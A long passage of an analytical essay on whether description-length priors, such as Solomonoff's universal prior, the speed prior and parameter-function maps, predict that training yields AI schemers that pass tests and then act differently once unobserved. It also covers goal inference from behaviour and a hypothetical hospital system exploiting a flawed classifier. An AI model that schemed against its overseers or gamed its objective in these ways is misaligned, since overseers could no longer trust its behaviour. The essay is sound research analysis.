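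The machine matters still more when the predictions guide actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They choose an arbitrary rule of conduct and construct an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent breaks it. They then build a universal prior that gives this environment most of the weight.

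While the agent follows the rule, the punishing environment and the normal ones produce the same observations, so the observations never change the odds between them. If the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that breaking the rule would be a disaster, however long it lives. It will keep following any rule worth more than 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the task is to guess binary digits and the rule gets every third one right, the agent will keep getting a third of them right, even though flipping a coin would get half.

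The bad machine that produces this prior isn't very exotic, at least in one direction, because by Leike and Hutter's bound it needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. They attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, since an agent that sometimes broke the rule would discover its mistake. But they warn that an agent that explores enough will also take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Developers who suspect scheming have a similar problem, because the observation that would settle the question is too dangerous to make.

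### Looking for a natural language

One remedy is to rule out contrived languages, which requires a definition of "contrived". Müller tried to find one. In his million-digit example, the bad machine can emulate the good one with a single bit, while the reverse takes about a million. Perhaps a machine is contrived if other machines need many bits to emulate it.

He turned this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which is fed random digits. After each digit, the machine responds to the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be a natural weight for the machine, whatever the starting point. Averaging over all machines with those weights would give a universal prior that favours no particular language.

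But the walk has no long-run pattern, as Müller showed by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. The first passes to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with 3/4, the third to the fourth with 7/8, and so on, so a walk that enters the chain has at least a 28.9% chance of never coming back. He could make the method work for certain restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

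He thinks every other attempt will fail too, because a machine's outputs are only names for things. If we swap two outputs of any machine, so that it prints "mailroom" where it used to print "dock" and the reverse, the new machine emulates others exactly as the old one did. A test based only on how machines emulate one another can't tell the two machines apart, even though the lengths of the two goals are swapped between them.

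Leike and Hutter consider a simpler requirement, that an acceptable machine and some standard machine can each emulate the other with a short program. This would exclude the worst cases, but it leaves open which machine should be the standard. The requirement would also have to be very strict. To guarantee that a 10-bit gap does not reverse, the two emulators together would have to take fewer than 10 bits, little more than one character of text.

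A defender can say that this demand is too high, because a task that takes a short program in one general-purpose language usually takes a short program in the others. On this view, the measures all track something real. Carlsmith calls the idea "simplicity realism" and suspects that many discussions assume it without saying so. He has the impression that different measures of complexity do often agree, but he doesn't want to assume that simplicity is objective, because the agreement could have other explanations. For example, the same kind of people may have designed all the languages for similar purposes. Agreement among programming languages would then be weak evidence about goals in a neural network.

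Carlsmith prefers to count parameters. The result then depends on the network's architecture, which can represent some things with fewer parameters than others, rather than on a choice of programming language. This seems the right direction for predicting what training produces, but it also means that nobody can work out the lengths by reasoning alone, as they might for a program in Python.

### Upper bounds on both sides

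Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so even in a fixed language, a quoted length is at best an upper bound. As the bounds improve, which of two goals looks more probable can keep switching.

Suppose a computer searches for short programs for the robot's possible goals. After a day, the shortest programs it has found are 12 bits for the dock and 15 for the mailroom, so the odds are 8 to 1 for the dock. After a month, it finds an 11-bit program for the mailroom, and the odds become 2 to 1 for the mailroom. After a year, it finds a 9-bit program for the dock, and the odds become 4 to 1 for the dock. The odds have reversed twice even though the search has only found shorter programs, and the engineers can't tell whether the odds will change again.

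Neth describes the general form of this problem. A program can approximate the universal prior of a string from below, and its estimate improves as it finds more programs that print the string. But a prediction is a ratio of two such priors, and an estimate of a ratio can become less accurate before it becomes more accurate.

Lower bounds would help, but Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms can establish them only up to some fixed length, even though almost all strings are more complex than that. The figures for goals in neural networks are guesses about what the programs would be like. Nobody has written those programs, so the figures aren't even upper bounds.

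### Charging for time

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program runs. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In a simple version of the idea, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has weight

2^(−ℓ) / t

so its total cost in bits is ℓ + log₂ t. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra digit. If the dock program, with its three-bit advantage, takes 16 times as many steps as the mailroom program, it pays four more bits for time and ends up one bit behind.

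Scheming requires extra thought, but this penalty for running time counts only slightly against it because the penalty is logarithmic. A scheming system that does 1% more computation than an honest one gets a penalty only 0.014 bits larger. It would have to run 128 times as long as the honest one to lose an advantage of 7 bits, and about a billion times as long to lose an advantage of 30 bits. The penalty also does little to exclude Christiano's simulated civilisations. A simulation of 10¹²⁰ steps adds 399 bits for its running time, which is small beside the tens of thousands of bits that a detailed theory of the world might take.

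A larger penalty for running time gives different results. Suppose every 1,000 steps adds one bit to the count, and an honest system takes 100,000 steps to answer a question where a scheming one takes 110,000. Running time then adds ten more bits to the scheming system's count than to the honest one's, which turns a 7-bit lead for the scheming system into a 3-bit deficit. How many steps to count as one bit is therefore another choice, and the ranking of goals can depend on it.

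Neither version fits a neural network very well. A network does a fixed amount of computation each time it processes an input, so there is no penalty for using the steps it has, and it can't add more. Time therefore limits what the network can compute in one pass. This limit can exclude a program, but it doesn't rank the programs that meet it.

### A degree of belief or a frequency

Even if everyone agreed on a language, a penalty for running time and the resulting lengths, odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming could mean two different things. They could express a credence, which is the degree of belief a rational person should have, or a frequency, which is the share of training runs that would produce a schemer if the developers repeated the training many times with different random starting points.

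A credence based on the bit count can differ from the frequency with which training produces schemers. Suppose developers repeat a training run 1,000 times, somehow learn each system's goal, and find that 300 of the systems are schemers. Someone who had only the bit count would have been 99.9% confident that a given system was a schemer, but anyone who learns the results of the 1,000 runs should use 30% instead. The original credence may have been reasonable given what the person knew, but it was a poor estimate of how often training produces schemers.

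Solomonoff offered his universal prior as a starting point for belief, but many Bayesians think no starting point is privileged. Sterkenburg describes this as the establishment view. It holds that rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to be consistent and to respond properly to evidence, but doesn't dictate the prior. On this view, Hubinger and his critics could start from different priors, reason without error and still disagree about a case that the tests cannot settle, and neither could use the universal prior to prove the other irrational.

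An estimate of a frequency, by contrast, can be right or wrong. Hubinger asks which system a training process will produce. That is a question about frequency, so a count of bits answers it only if training selects programs roughly in proportion to their weights. With Scientist AI, the designers could make the equivalent assumption true, because Bengio and colleagues intend the system to weigh theories by a prior its designers choose. If they choose a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, and the network learns to apply it accurately, the weight is also the frequency with which the system samples that theory.

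### Whether "short" means more than "probable"

Any probability distribution has a matching code that gives probable outcomes short codewords. If training produces scheming goals 90% of the time, a code exists in which "scheming" takes one digit. Someone might argue from this that training must favour short programs, because every probability distribution does.

That makes the link between length and probability true by definition, and so useless for prediction. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". He imagines a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. If half of them are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man. If eight of them are men with brown hair and a dog, it takes about seven bits to establish that the murderer is one of those eight. The first hypothesis is "simpler" only in the sense that it covers more people. Occam's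 razor is a substantive claim because it defines simplicity independently of probability, then says that simple hypotheses are more probable. An argument that scheming is likely because scheming goals are simple also needs an independent definition of simplicity.

Any distribution over infinitely many programs has to favour short ones, but only in a weak sense. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. So every program beyond some length has a probability below 1/1,000, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold. But that length could be anything, so the most probable program could be a million digits long, and a 15-bit goal could be more probable than a 12-bit one.

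There is a theorem with more content, though it turns out to say little about goals. If a computable process produces x with probability ρ(x), and K(ρ) is the length of the shortest description of that process, then a result in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* implies that

ρ(x) ≤ 2^(K(ρ)) × M(x)

where M is a version of the universal prior. A process that is easy to describe can't often produce things that are hard to describe. Suppose a training process takes 5,000 bits to describe, and x is a table of answers that takes a million. The process then produces x with probability of roughly 2⁻⁹⁹⁵'⁰⁰⁰ at most. For a goal of 60 bits, however, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 2⁴'⁹⁴⁰. Every probability is below that, so the theorem leaves the process free to produce a 60-bit goal always, never or anything in between. A realistic description would also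 have to include the training data, which would raise the ceiling further.

Carlsmith discusses a related result for neural networks, the Levin bound, which says that the probability of drawing parameters that compute a given function falls exponentially as the function's complexity rises, up to a constant. One summary he read made the bound look nearly vacuous, because the constant absorbs a description of the distribution, and probable functions are easy to encode once the distribution is given. He reports that Mingard, who applied the bound to neural networks, considers it non-trivial, though Carlsmith doesn't yet understand why. The inequality above suggests that both views could be right, because the bound is informative about functions much more complex than the distribution but not about a choice between short goals.

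The universal prior's record as a predictor can't supply the missing justification either. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that if a predictor has weight w in any mixture of predictors, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's loss by at most −log₂ w bits, where the loss on each digit is minus the logarithm of the probability given to it. The proof holds however the weights are chosen, so long and short hypotheses get the same kind of guarantee. If the robot's 20-bit weekend goal has a weight of 1/2, for example, the mixture loses at most one bit more than a predictor that used the weekend rule from the start.

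Sterkenburg concluded in his earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, that the theory of the universal prior can't justify Occam's razor. He argues that what looks like a preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that an algorithm can capture the pattern in the data. The dock goal and the mailroom goal both meet that assumption, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

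### The cube factory and the coin

Hubinger defended the particular weights 2⁻ⁿ by saying that coin flips treat 0 and 1 alike. This argument relies on the principle of indifference. The problem with that principle, which Belrose and Pope raised, is that its answers depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides at most one foot long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. These are the same cubes whose faces have an area of a quarter of a square foot or less, so if every area is equally likely instead, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The same event therefore carries one, two or three bits, depending on whether the cubes are described by length, area or volume.

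Michael Huemer, another philosopher, proposed in 2009 that we should apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that are basic in the order of explanation. If the factory has a dial that sets the length of a cut, the length explains the volume, so we should spread probability evenly over lengths. If it pours a measured quantity of metal into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, and we should spread probability evenly over volumes. The proposal also applies to Carlsmith's question about where Bob went for dinner. If Bob picks a cuisine before he picks a restaurant, the ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one should have little effect on the probability that he ate at a Chinese one.

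Huemer's restriction excludes some of the counts when applied to trained networks. A network's random starting values, training data and update rule explain its parameters, and the parameters explain whatever goal it has. Indifference over goals or functions is therefore misplaced, as the parody about addition also suggested, because they come last in this chain of explanation. Digits on a tape aren't in the chain at all, because no tape had a part in producing the network. The restriction favours the random starting values, but these need no principle of indifference, because developers choose their distribution and researchers can sample from it and see what results.

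A defender of the tape can answer that the coin flips are at least neutral between goals, whereas the result of counting goals directly depends on how finely one divides them.

However, the coin flips become a goal only when a machine reads them. With the original machine, a fair coin writes the 15-bit mailroom program with probability 1/32,768. With the machine that reads 0 as "go to the mailroom", the same coin produces that goal with probability at least 1/2. Both calculations treat 0 and 1 as equally likely, but the goal's probability changes with the machine, just as the probabilities for the cubes change when volumes replace lengths. The defence therefore moves the paradox into the choice of reference machine, where Müller found no way to remove it.

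Treating each bit of a program as the flip of a fair coin is also a choice. If the coin instead lands on 0 two times out of three, the program 000 has probability 8/27 and the program 111 has probability 1/27. The first is then eight times as probable as the second, a difference of three bits, even though the programs are the same length. Neither coin had anything to do with how developers trained the network, although the fair coin seems more natural.

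### Simple worlds and simple goals

Most people trust Occam's razor because simple theories have often turned out to be right, not because of coin flips. Something similar may explain why neural networks generalise. If patterns in the real world tend to be simple, a learning process that favours simple patterns will predict well, and engineers will keep using it.

Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't apply to goals. A preference for simplicity might make a network's model of the world more accurate, but unless some strong form of moral realism holds, there are no "true goals" for the network to discover. If the dock goal and the mailroom goal earn the same reward, neither is a better description of anything, so the success of simple theories in physics gives no reason to expect the simpler goal.

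A preference for simplicity might still extend to goals. Carlsmith compares this to a person who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, because simple theories have worked well on questions that do have answers. Whether this happens in a network depends on where its preference comes from. If the architecture makes short descriptions easier to reach for everything the network stores, that should include its goals. If the network learns simple models of the world only because they predict better, training doesn't favor simple goals over others that lead to equally good predictions and performance. Both explanations imply that the network will learn simple models of the world, so evidence that networks learn simple patterns from data can't decide between them.

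## Whether there is a definite goal to count

Counting the bits of a goal assumes that the program has one. Hubinger made this assumption when he gave every candidate program a goal slot, and the robot's engineers made it when they asked whether the robot was heading for the dock or the mailroom. Some researchers instead treat "the program has no goal" as another hypothesis to compare with the others.

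### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and how the thing is built. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two into a calculation.

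They discuss three examples. For a falling stone, the physical stance works better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". For AlphaGo's policy network, which chose moves in the board game Go, a mechanical description would be a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

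Orseau and colleagues use "device" for anything described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and "agent" for anything described by what it tries to achieve. Each device d and each goal u has a prior weight w and gives some probability to the observed behaviour:

device total = the sum of w(d) × P(behaviour | d) over all devices d

agent total = the sum of w(u) × P(behaviour | u) over all goals u

If agents and devices start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

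P(agent | behaviour) = agent total / (agent total + device total)

In the general version, the weights are 2 to the power of minus the length, as in the universal prior. The experiments used simpler weights. In them, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, have equal weight. An agent usually takes a fastest route to its balloon but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device can also make mistakes, but its rule sets its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ rules, and it takes 48 bits to pick one.

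The table converts the published results into bits. A smaller number means that the hypothesis gave the behaviour a higher probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 bits | 16.3 bits | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 bits | 103.9 bits | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
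| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 bits | 54.1 bits | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 bits | 207.9 bits | 12 to 1 for a device |

The triangle that went to the magenta balloon had no goal of its own, since the experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves. The odds of 940 to 1 therefore measure how well a goal describes the path and aren't evidence of anything inside the triangle. The method also picks one of the two descriptions even when neither fits, as with the random moves.

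The result of another run depends heavily on which agents are on the list. In that run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description wins by 40 bits if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description wins by 49 bits if they may occasionally change goals. Changing only the definition of "agent" therefore moves the odds by 89 bits.

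### How much a longer goal should lose

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write a more general weight for this kind of calculation:

w(u) = 2^(−λℓ(u))

Here u is a utility function, which gives outcomes a score, and ℓ(u) is its length in bits. The constant λ sets how quickly the weight falls as the length grows. They call this a speed prior, although running time doesn't appear in it. With λ = 1, as in the universal prior, the dock's three-bit lead over the mailroom gives it odds of 8 to 1. With λ = 2 the odds are 64 to 1, and with λ = 0 they are even. If the weight halves only every 50 bits, λ is 0.02 and the odds are just 1.04 to 1. Carlsmith's doubts about the simplicity argument are partly about the size of this constant.

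Orseau and colleagues suggest λ = 2 for goals in a version of their method that penalizes devices for computing time but does not penalize agents for planning. Without a correction, nearly everything might look like an agent, and doubling the penalty on goals is meant to compensate. The adjustment is reasonable, but they chose it to make the comparison give sensible results, so it provides no independent evidence about the right value of λ.

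If running time isn't counted, devices have a different advantage. A universal set of devices includes interpreters, which take a goal and compute what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, any agent description can be rewritten as a device description about 200 bits longer, so the agent description can never be much more than 200 bits shorter than the shortest device description.

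Xu and Rivera propose measuring how much more likely a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) is to come from optimising for a random reward function than from choosing actions at random. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, so random choice produces any given one about one time in a million. If one in a thousand random reward functions leads to a certain policy, it scores about 1,000. They also describe a measure by Kosoy, which subtracts the length of a goal from the length of the simplest policy that pursues it equally well. If that policy takes a million bits and the goal takes 1,000, the score is 999,000, while random behaviour scores close to zero.

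Measuring goal-directedness proved difficult in practice. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to recognise goal-directed policies in a simulated taxi game. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no goal fitted its behaviour. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

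### A goal for every behaviour

Describing a system's behaviour in terms of a goal is easier than it may seem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The attribution is permissible if, supposing those beliefs are true, the system's behaviour gives it the best chance of achieving the goal.

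McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible attribution of a goal and beliefs. For example, the theorist can always pick a goal that nothing the system does could make more or less likely. They also show that a behaviour can be the only best one for some goal and beliefs exactly when it involves no chance. The theorist can say that a thrown stone believes it can't succeed unless it follows exactly the parabola it takes. Choosing between two actions by chance can't be the only best behaviour, because always taking either action would do just as well.

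They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, behaviour alone can't distinguish agents from everything else. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't identify which attributions are more natural, and suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can compute.

A length-weighted prior seems to supply what is missing when the system pursues its goal competently. The belief that only this exact behaviour will succeed has to spell out the behaviour, so it is about as long as the behaviour itself. "Win at Go" is much shorter than a list of moves for every position. The argument fails for systems that make systematic mistakes, including people.

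### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Most assume that people act in their own interests apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each state, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if

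p(R) = π

Observers see only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that they know π perfectly, including what the person would do in every state, so observing more behaviour could not help. Even then, any reward function is consistent with π, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π.

Suppose a courier takes every parcel to the mailroom, except that when she is on the phone she goes to the dock. At least five pairs explain this:

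| Planner | Reward | Her trips to the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best action, except when on the phone | Parcels reach the mailroom | Mistakes |
| Do what the courier does, whatever the reward | Everything scores zero | Neither right nor wrong |
| Always choose the best action | Doing exactly what the courier does | Intended |
| Always choose the worst action | Not doing what the courier does | Mistakes, like everything else she does |
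| Choose the worst action, except when on the phone | Parcels don't reach the mailroom | Her only successes |

Most people would choose the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like those in the next three rows degenerate, and show that preferring short descriptions doesn't rule them out. The last row reverses both parts of the first.

The proof starts with the shortest pair that explains the policy, whatever it is. Suppose it takes L bits. Running its planner on its reward produces π, and the instruction to do this is short. Given π, a few more instructions produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the second row, write a planner that always outputs π and set the reward to zero. For the third, give a score of 1 to whatever action π would take and 0 to all others, and use a planner that picks the highest score. For the fourth, reverse the signs of that reward and pick the lowest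 score. If these instructions never take more than c bits,

length of each degenerate pair ≤ L + c

No pair is shorter than L, so the degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the shortest pair. A language in which the instructions are this short is called c-reasonable. A condition like this is necessary because a contrived language could give the sensible pair a one-digit program.

A planner-reward pair and its negative also have descriptions of nearly the same length. If taking a parcel to the mailroom scores 1 and taking it to the dock scores 0, a planner that maximises the score chooses the mailroom. If the mailroom instead scores −1 and the dock still scores 0, a planner that minimises the score also chooses the mailroom. The second description differs from the first only by "min" in place of "max" and a minus sign. But an assistant that maximises the reward it infers will take parcels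 to the mailroom if it infers the first reward and to the dock if it infers the second.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. If the sensible pair were the shortest and c were 10 bits, the sensible pair could be up to 1,024 times as probable as any one of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that the sensible pair is longer, but they state this as a conjecture.

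Their main reason is that describing human irrationality takes a lot of information. In one experiment, people were shown the last digits of their social security numbers, and the digits affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would need the size of this bias for each kind of product, along with hundreds of other biases. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even the same person gives different answers on different occasions. A sensible pair has to settle these disagreements, but behaviour alone doesn't settle them.

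This is plausible but not a proof. Suppose the courier's policy takes 200 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 210, and the sensible pair takes 240. Under the universal prior, each degenerate pair is then at least a billion times as probable as the sensible one. The sensible pair's negative might take 238 bits or 242, which would make it four times or a quarter as probable as the sensible pair.

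Penalizing running time doesn't help either. The planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy, because it only runs the policy. Others suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

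One critic objected that the argument would also stop Occam's razor from finding the laws of physics. We could describe the history of the universe by sensible laws and initial conditions, or by a "law" that contains the entire history and needs no initial conditions. Another participant doubted that people have a reward in their heads that they try to maximise. The shortest way to predict their behaviour might then involve no planners or rewards, so the shortest pair of planner and reward would naturally look strange.

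*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, explains why the problem matters more for preferences than for physics. No observation can change the odds between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The choice between them makes no practical difference, because both predict the same orbits. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI built to satisfy those preferences will act differently depending on which account it uses.

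A reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps the person wants coffee, or perhaps they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. An AI that accepts the second explanation might help them cut down. By similar reasoning, an AI might conclude that people really want heroin, and are mistaken not to take it, because they would want it after trying it.

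### Extra assumptions and a look inside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing information has to come from "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. The strongest is that people always choose what they want. Economists use it to infer preferences from purchases, and it is often a good approximation, but it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail. A weaker option is to assume at first that people are roughly rational, then adjust the planner to fit their systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. This agreement must rest on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity, so people's judgements could be a source of normative assumptions.

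The mechanism that produces the behaviour may also help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only two specific cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She might want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action.

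If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. However, this works only if we know that a variable called "chance of winning" really stands for that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain or a trained network. But an engineer who can establish what the parts represent has evidence beyond the behaviour, so the theorem no longer applies.

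### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

Belrose and Pope question whether an AI system usually contains a definite goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they distinguish goal realism, which holds that goals are real parts of a system that explain what it does, from goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a summary of patterns of behaviour. They prefer reductionism. On this view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise them as a goal. The difference affects the counting argument because Huemer's restriction would allow indifference over goals only if goals explained behaviour.

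They argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information its current goal doesn't need, and can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal.

Suppose the robot needs 30 bits to store a list of turns for each building, while a route finder that can read floor plans takes 3,000 bits. For forty buildings, the lists are shorter, at 1,200 bits in total. Beyond a hundred buildings, the route finder is shorter. Hubinger's hard and varied training tasks are like the larger set of buildings, where general planning takes fewer bits. A general planner needs a destination, but it might have many destinations, each tied to particular situations, instead of a single slot for one.

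Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system might not be its goal in the ordinary sense. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the number of plans becomes enormous, they expect the system to find some that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give such a plan an extreme score.

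This example shows that a system can search for ways to meet an objective without pursuing it by every possible means. But in the example, the objective is a classifier with a narrow understanding of medicine, and the search consists of picking from a language model's suggestions. The example is less reassuring about a system that understands the world well and plans from its own knowledge.

One critic replied in the essay's discussion that some humans do seem to have internal goals. People may not have a neat slot for a goal, but one could presumably change something in a person's brain so that the person consistently pursued a different one. Humans also scheme against those who supervise or select them. An argument that AI systems won't have such goals therefore has to explain how they differ from people. The critic was sympathetic to the claim that the first very useful AI systems might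 not have hidden internal goals, so the disagreement is partly about which systems the argument covers.

### What the frog snaps at

Belrose and Pope argue that goal realism led the philosopher Jerry Fodor to reject the theory of natural selection. A frog snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots. If nearly every black dot in its surroundings is a fly, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor concluded that selection can't favour one aim over the other. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has an aim with such precise content. Belrose and Pope agree, and say that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet.

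Fodor's puzzle combines two questions. The first is whether the frog would snap at a black pellet. If it has never met one, its past behaviour doesn't answer this, but an experimenter can throw a pellet and find out. If the frog snaps at every small black dot, whether fly or pellet, the second question is whether it wants black dots and is getting them, or wants flies and mistakes pellets for them. These are two ways to divide the same behaviour into a planner and a reward, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by throwing pellets.

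Goal reductionism gives a good answer to the second question. Belrose and Pope note that a goal can't change without changing behaviour in some possible situation, and that a difference which never affects behaviour would have no practical consequences. If two descriptions of a goal agree on all inputs, there may be no fact about which is right. The exceptions are when the mechanism has separate parts for wanting and seeing, as Alice's program might, or when someone extracts the goal and gives it to another system.

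Scheming raises the first kind of question, because a schemer that passes every test still acts differently once it gets the chance. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns in behaviour can still ask which pattern a network has, including on untested inputs. Correct behaviour in likely situations isn't enough if the situations change. One reader of the essay pointed to fertility rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China, where people live in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved.

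A goal reductionist can still count bits, but in the whole program rather than in the goal. A robot that stores only lists of turns doesn't contain the word "dock" or "mailroom", so the dock's three-bit advantage disappears. Suppose the lists for the two destinations are equally long in the first forty buildings, but in the forty-first the route to the basement dock takes eight more bits than the route to the second-floor mailroom. The program that goes to the mailroom is then eight bits shorter and favoured by 256 to 1.

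## Whether trained networks follow description length

The dock goal's odds of 8 to 1 over the mailroom goal, like every other figure obtained by halving, assume that each extra bit in a program's length makes training half as likely to produce it. Researchers can test part of this assumption because they can measure bits in a neural network without choosing a programming language, by setting the weights at random many times and recording how often each behaviour appears.

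### How many settings compute the same function

The parameter-function map pairs each setting of a network's parameters with the function the network then computes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) use this map to define a probability for every function. Developers start training from parameters drawn at random from a distribution they choose, and a function's probability is the chance that a network with such parameters computes it. If that probability is 2⁻ᵇ, random draws produce the function as often as coin flips write a given program of b bits, so b is analogous to the program's length.

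A network with one unit and two inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to check by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the bias can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings.

| Function | Settings | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44.4% | 1.17 |
| Always 1 | 4 | 14.8% | 2.75 |
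| Each of eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 | 3.7% | 4.75 |

The lengths in the last column come from the network and the distribution of its starting values. Both help produce a trained network, as Huemer's restriction on the principle of indifference requires, whereas a coin and a tape do not. But these lengths need not match anyone's idea of simplicity. "Always 0" and "always 1" seem equally simple, yet "always 0" has three times the share because the unit outputs 0 when the result is exactly zero. "The inputs are not both 1" seems hardly more complicated than "both inputs are 1", but no setting computes it.

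Suppose someone draws the robot's weights at random and discards every network that fails in any of the forty buildings. As with programs, the surviving functions keep their relative shares. If the functions that send the robot to the dock in the forty-first building have eight times the share of those that send it to the mailroom, then eight of every nine surviving networks send it to the dock. One could therefore forecast the result of training from bit counts if shares follow description length and if training picks functions roughly in proportion to their shares.

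### A ceiling without a floor

The main theoretical reason to expect shares to follow description length is the simplicity-bias bound, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a wide class of processes that turn inputs into outputs:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − c)

P(x) is the probability that a random input gives the output x. K̃(x) is an estimate of x's Kolmogorov complexity, usually made with a method like those used to compress computer files. The constants a and c depend on the process that maps inputs to outputs. Researchers can fit them from a small sample and often predict them without sampling, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*. The bound applies when the process is simple to describe and has many more inputs than outputs. For a neural network, the inputs are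 parameter settings and the outputs are functions.

The formula resembles Levin's coding theorem but gives only an upper limit on an output's probability. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but simple outputs can be rare too.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compared two shapes that RNA chains 15 units long can fold into. Both shapes have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but random sequences fold into one about 560 times as often as the other, a difference of 9.1 bits. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form.

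A gap like that could easily reverse the robot's odds. Suppose the mailroom function's description is three bits longer than the dock function's, so its probability ceiling is one-eighth as high. If the mailroom function is at its ceiling and the dock function's probability is 1/560 of its own ceiling, the mailroom function is 70 times as probable.

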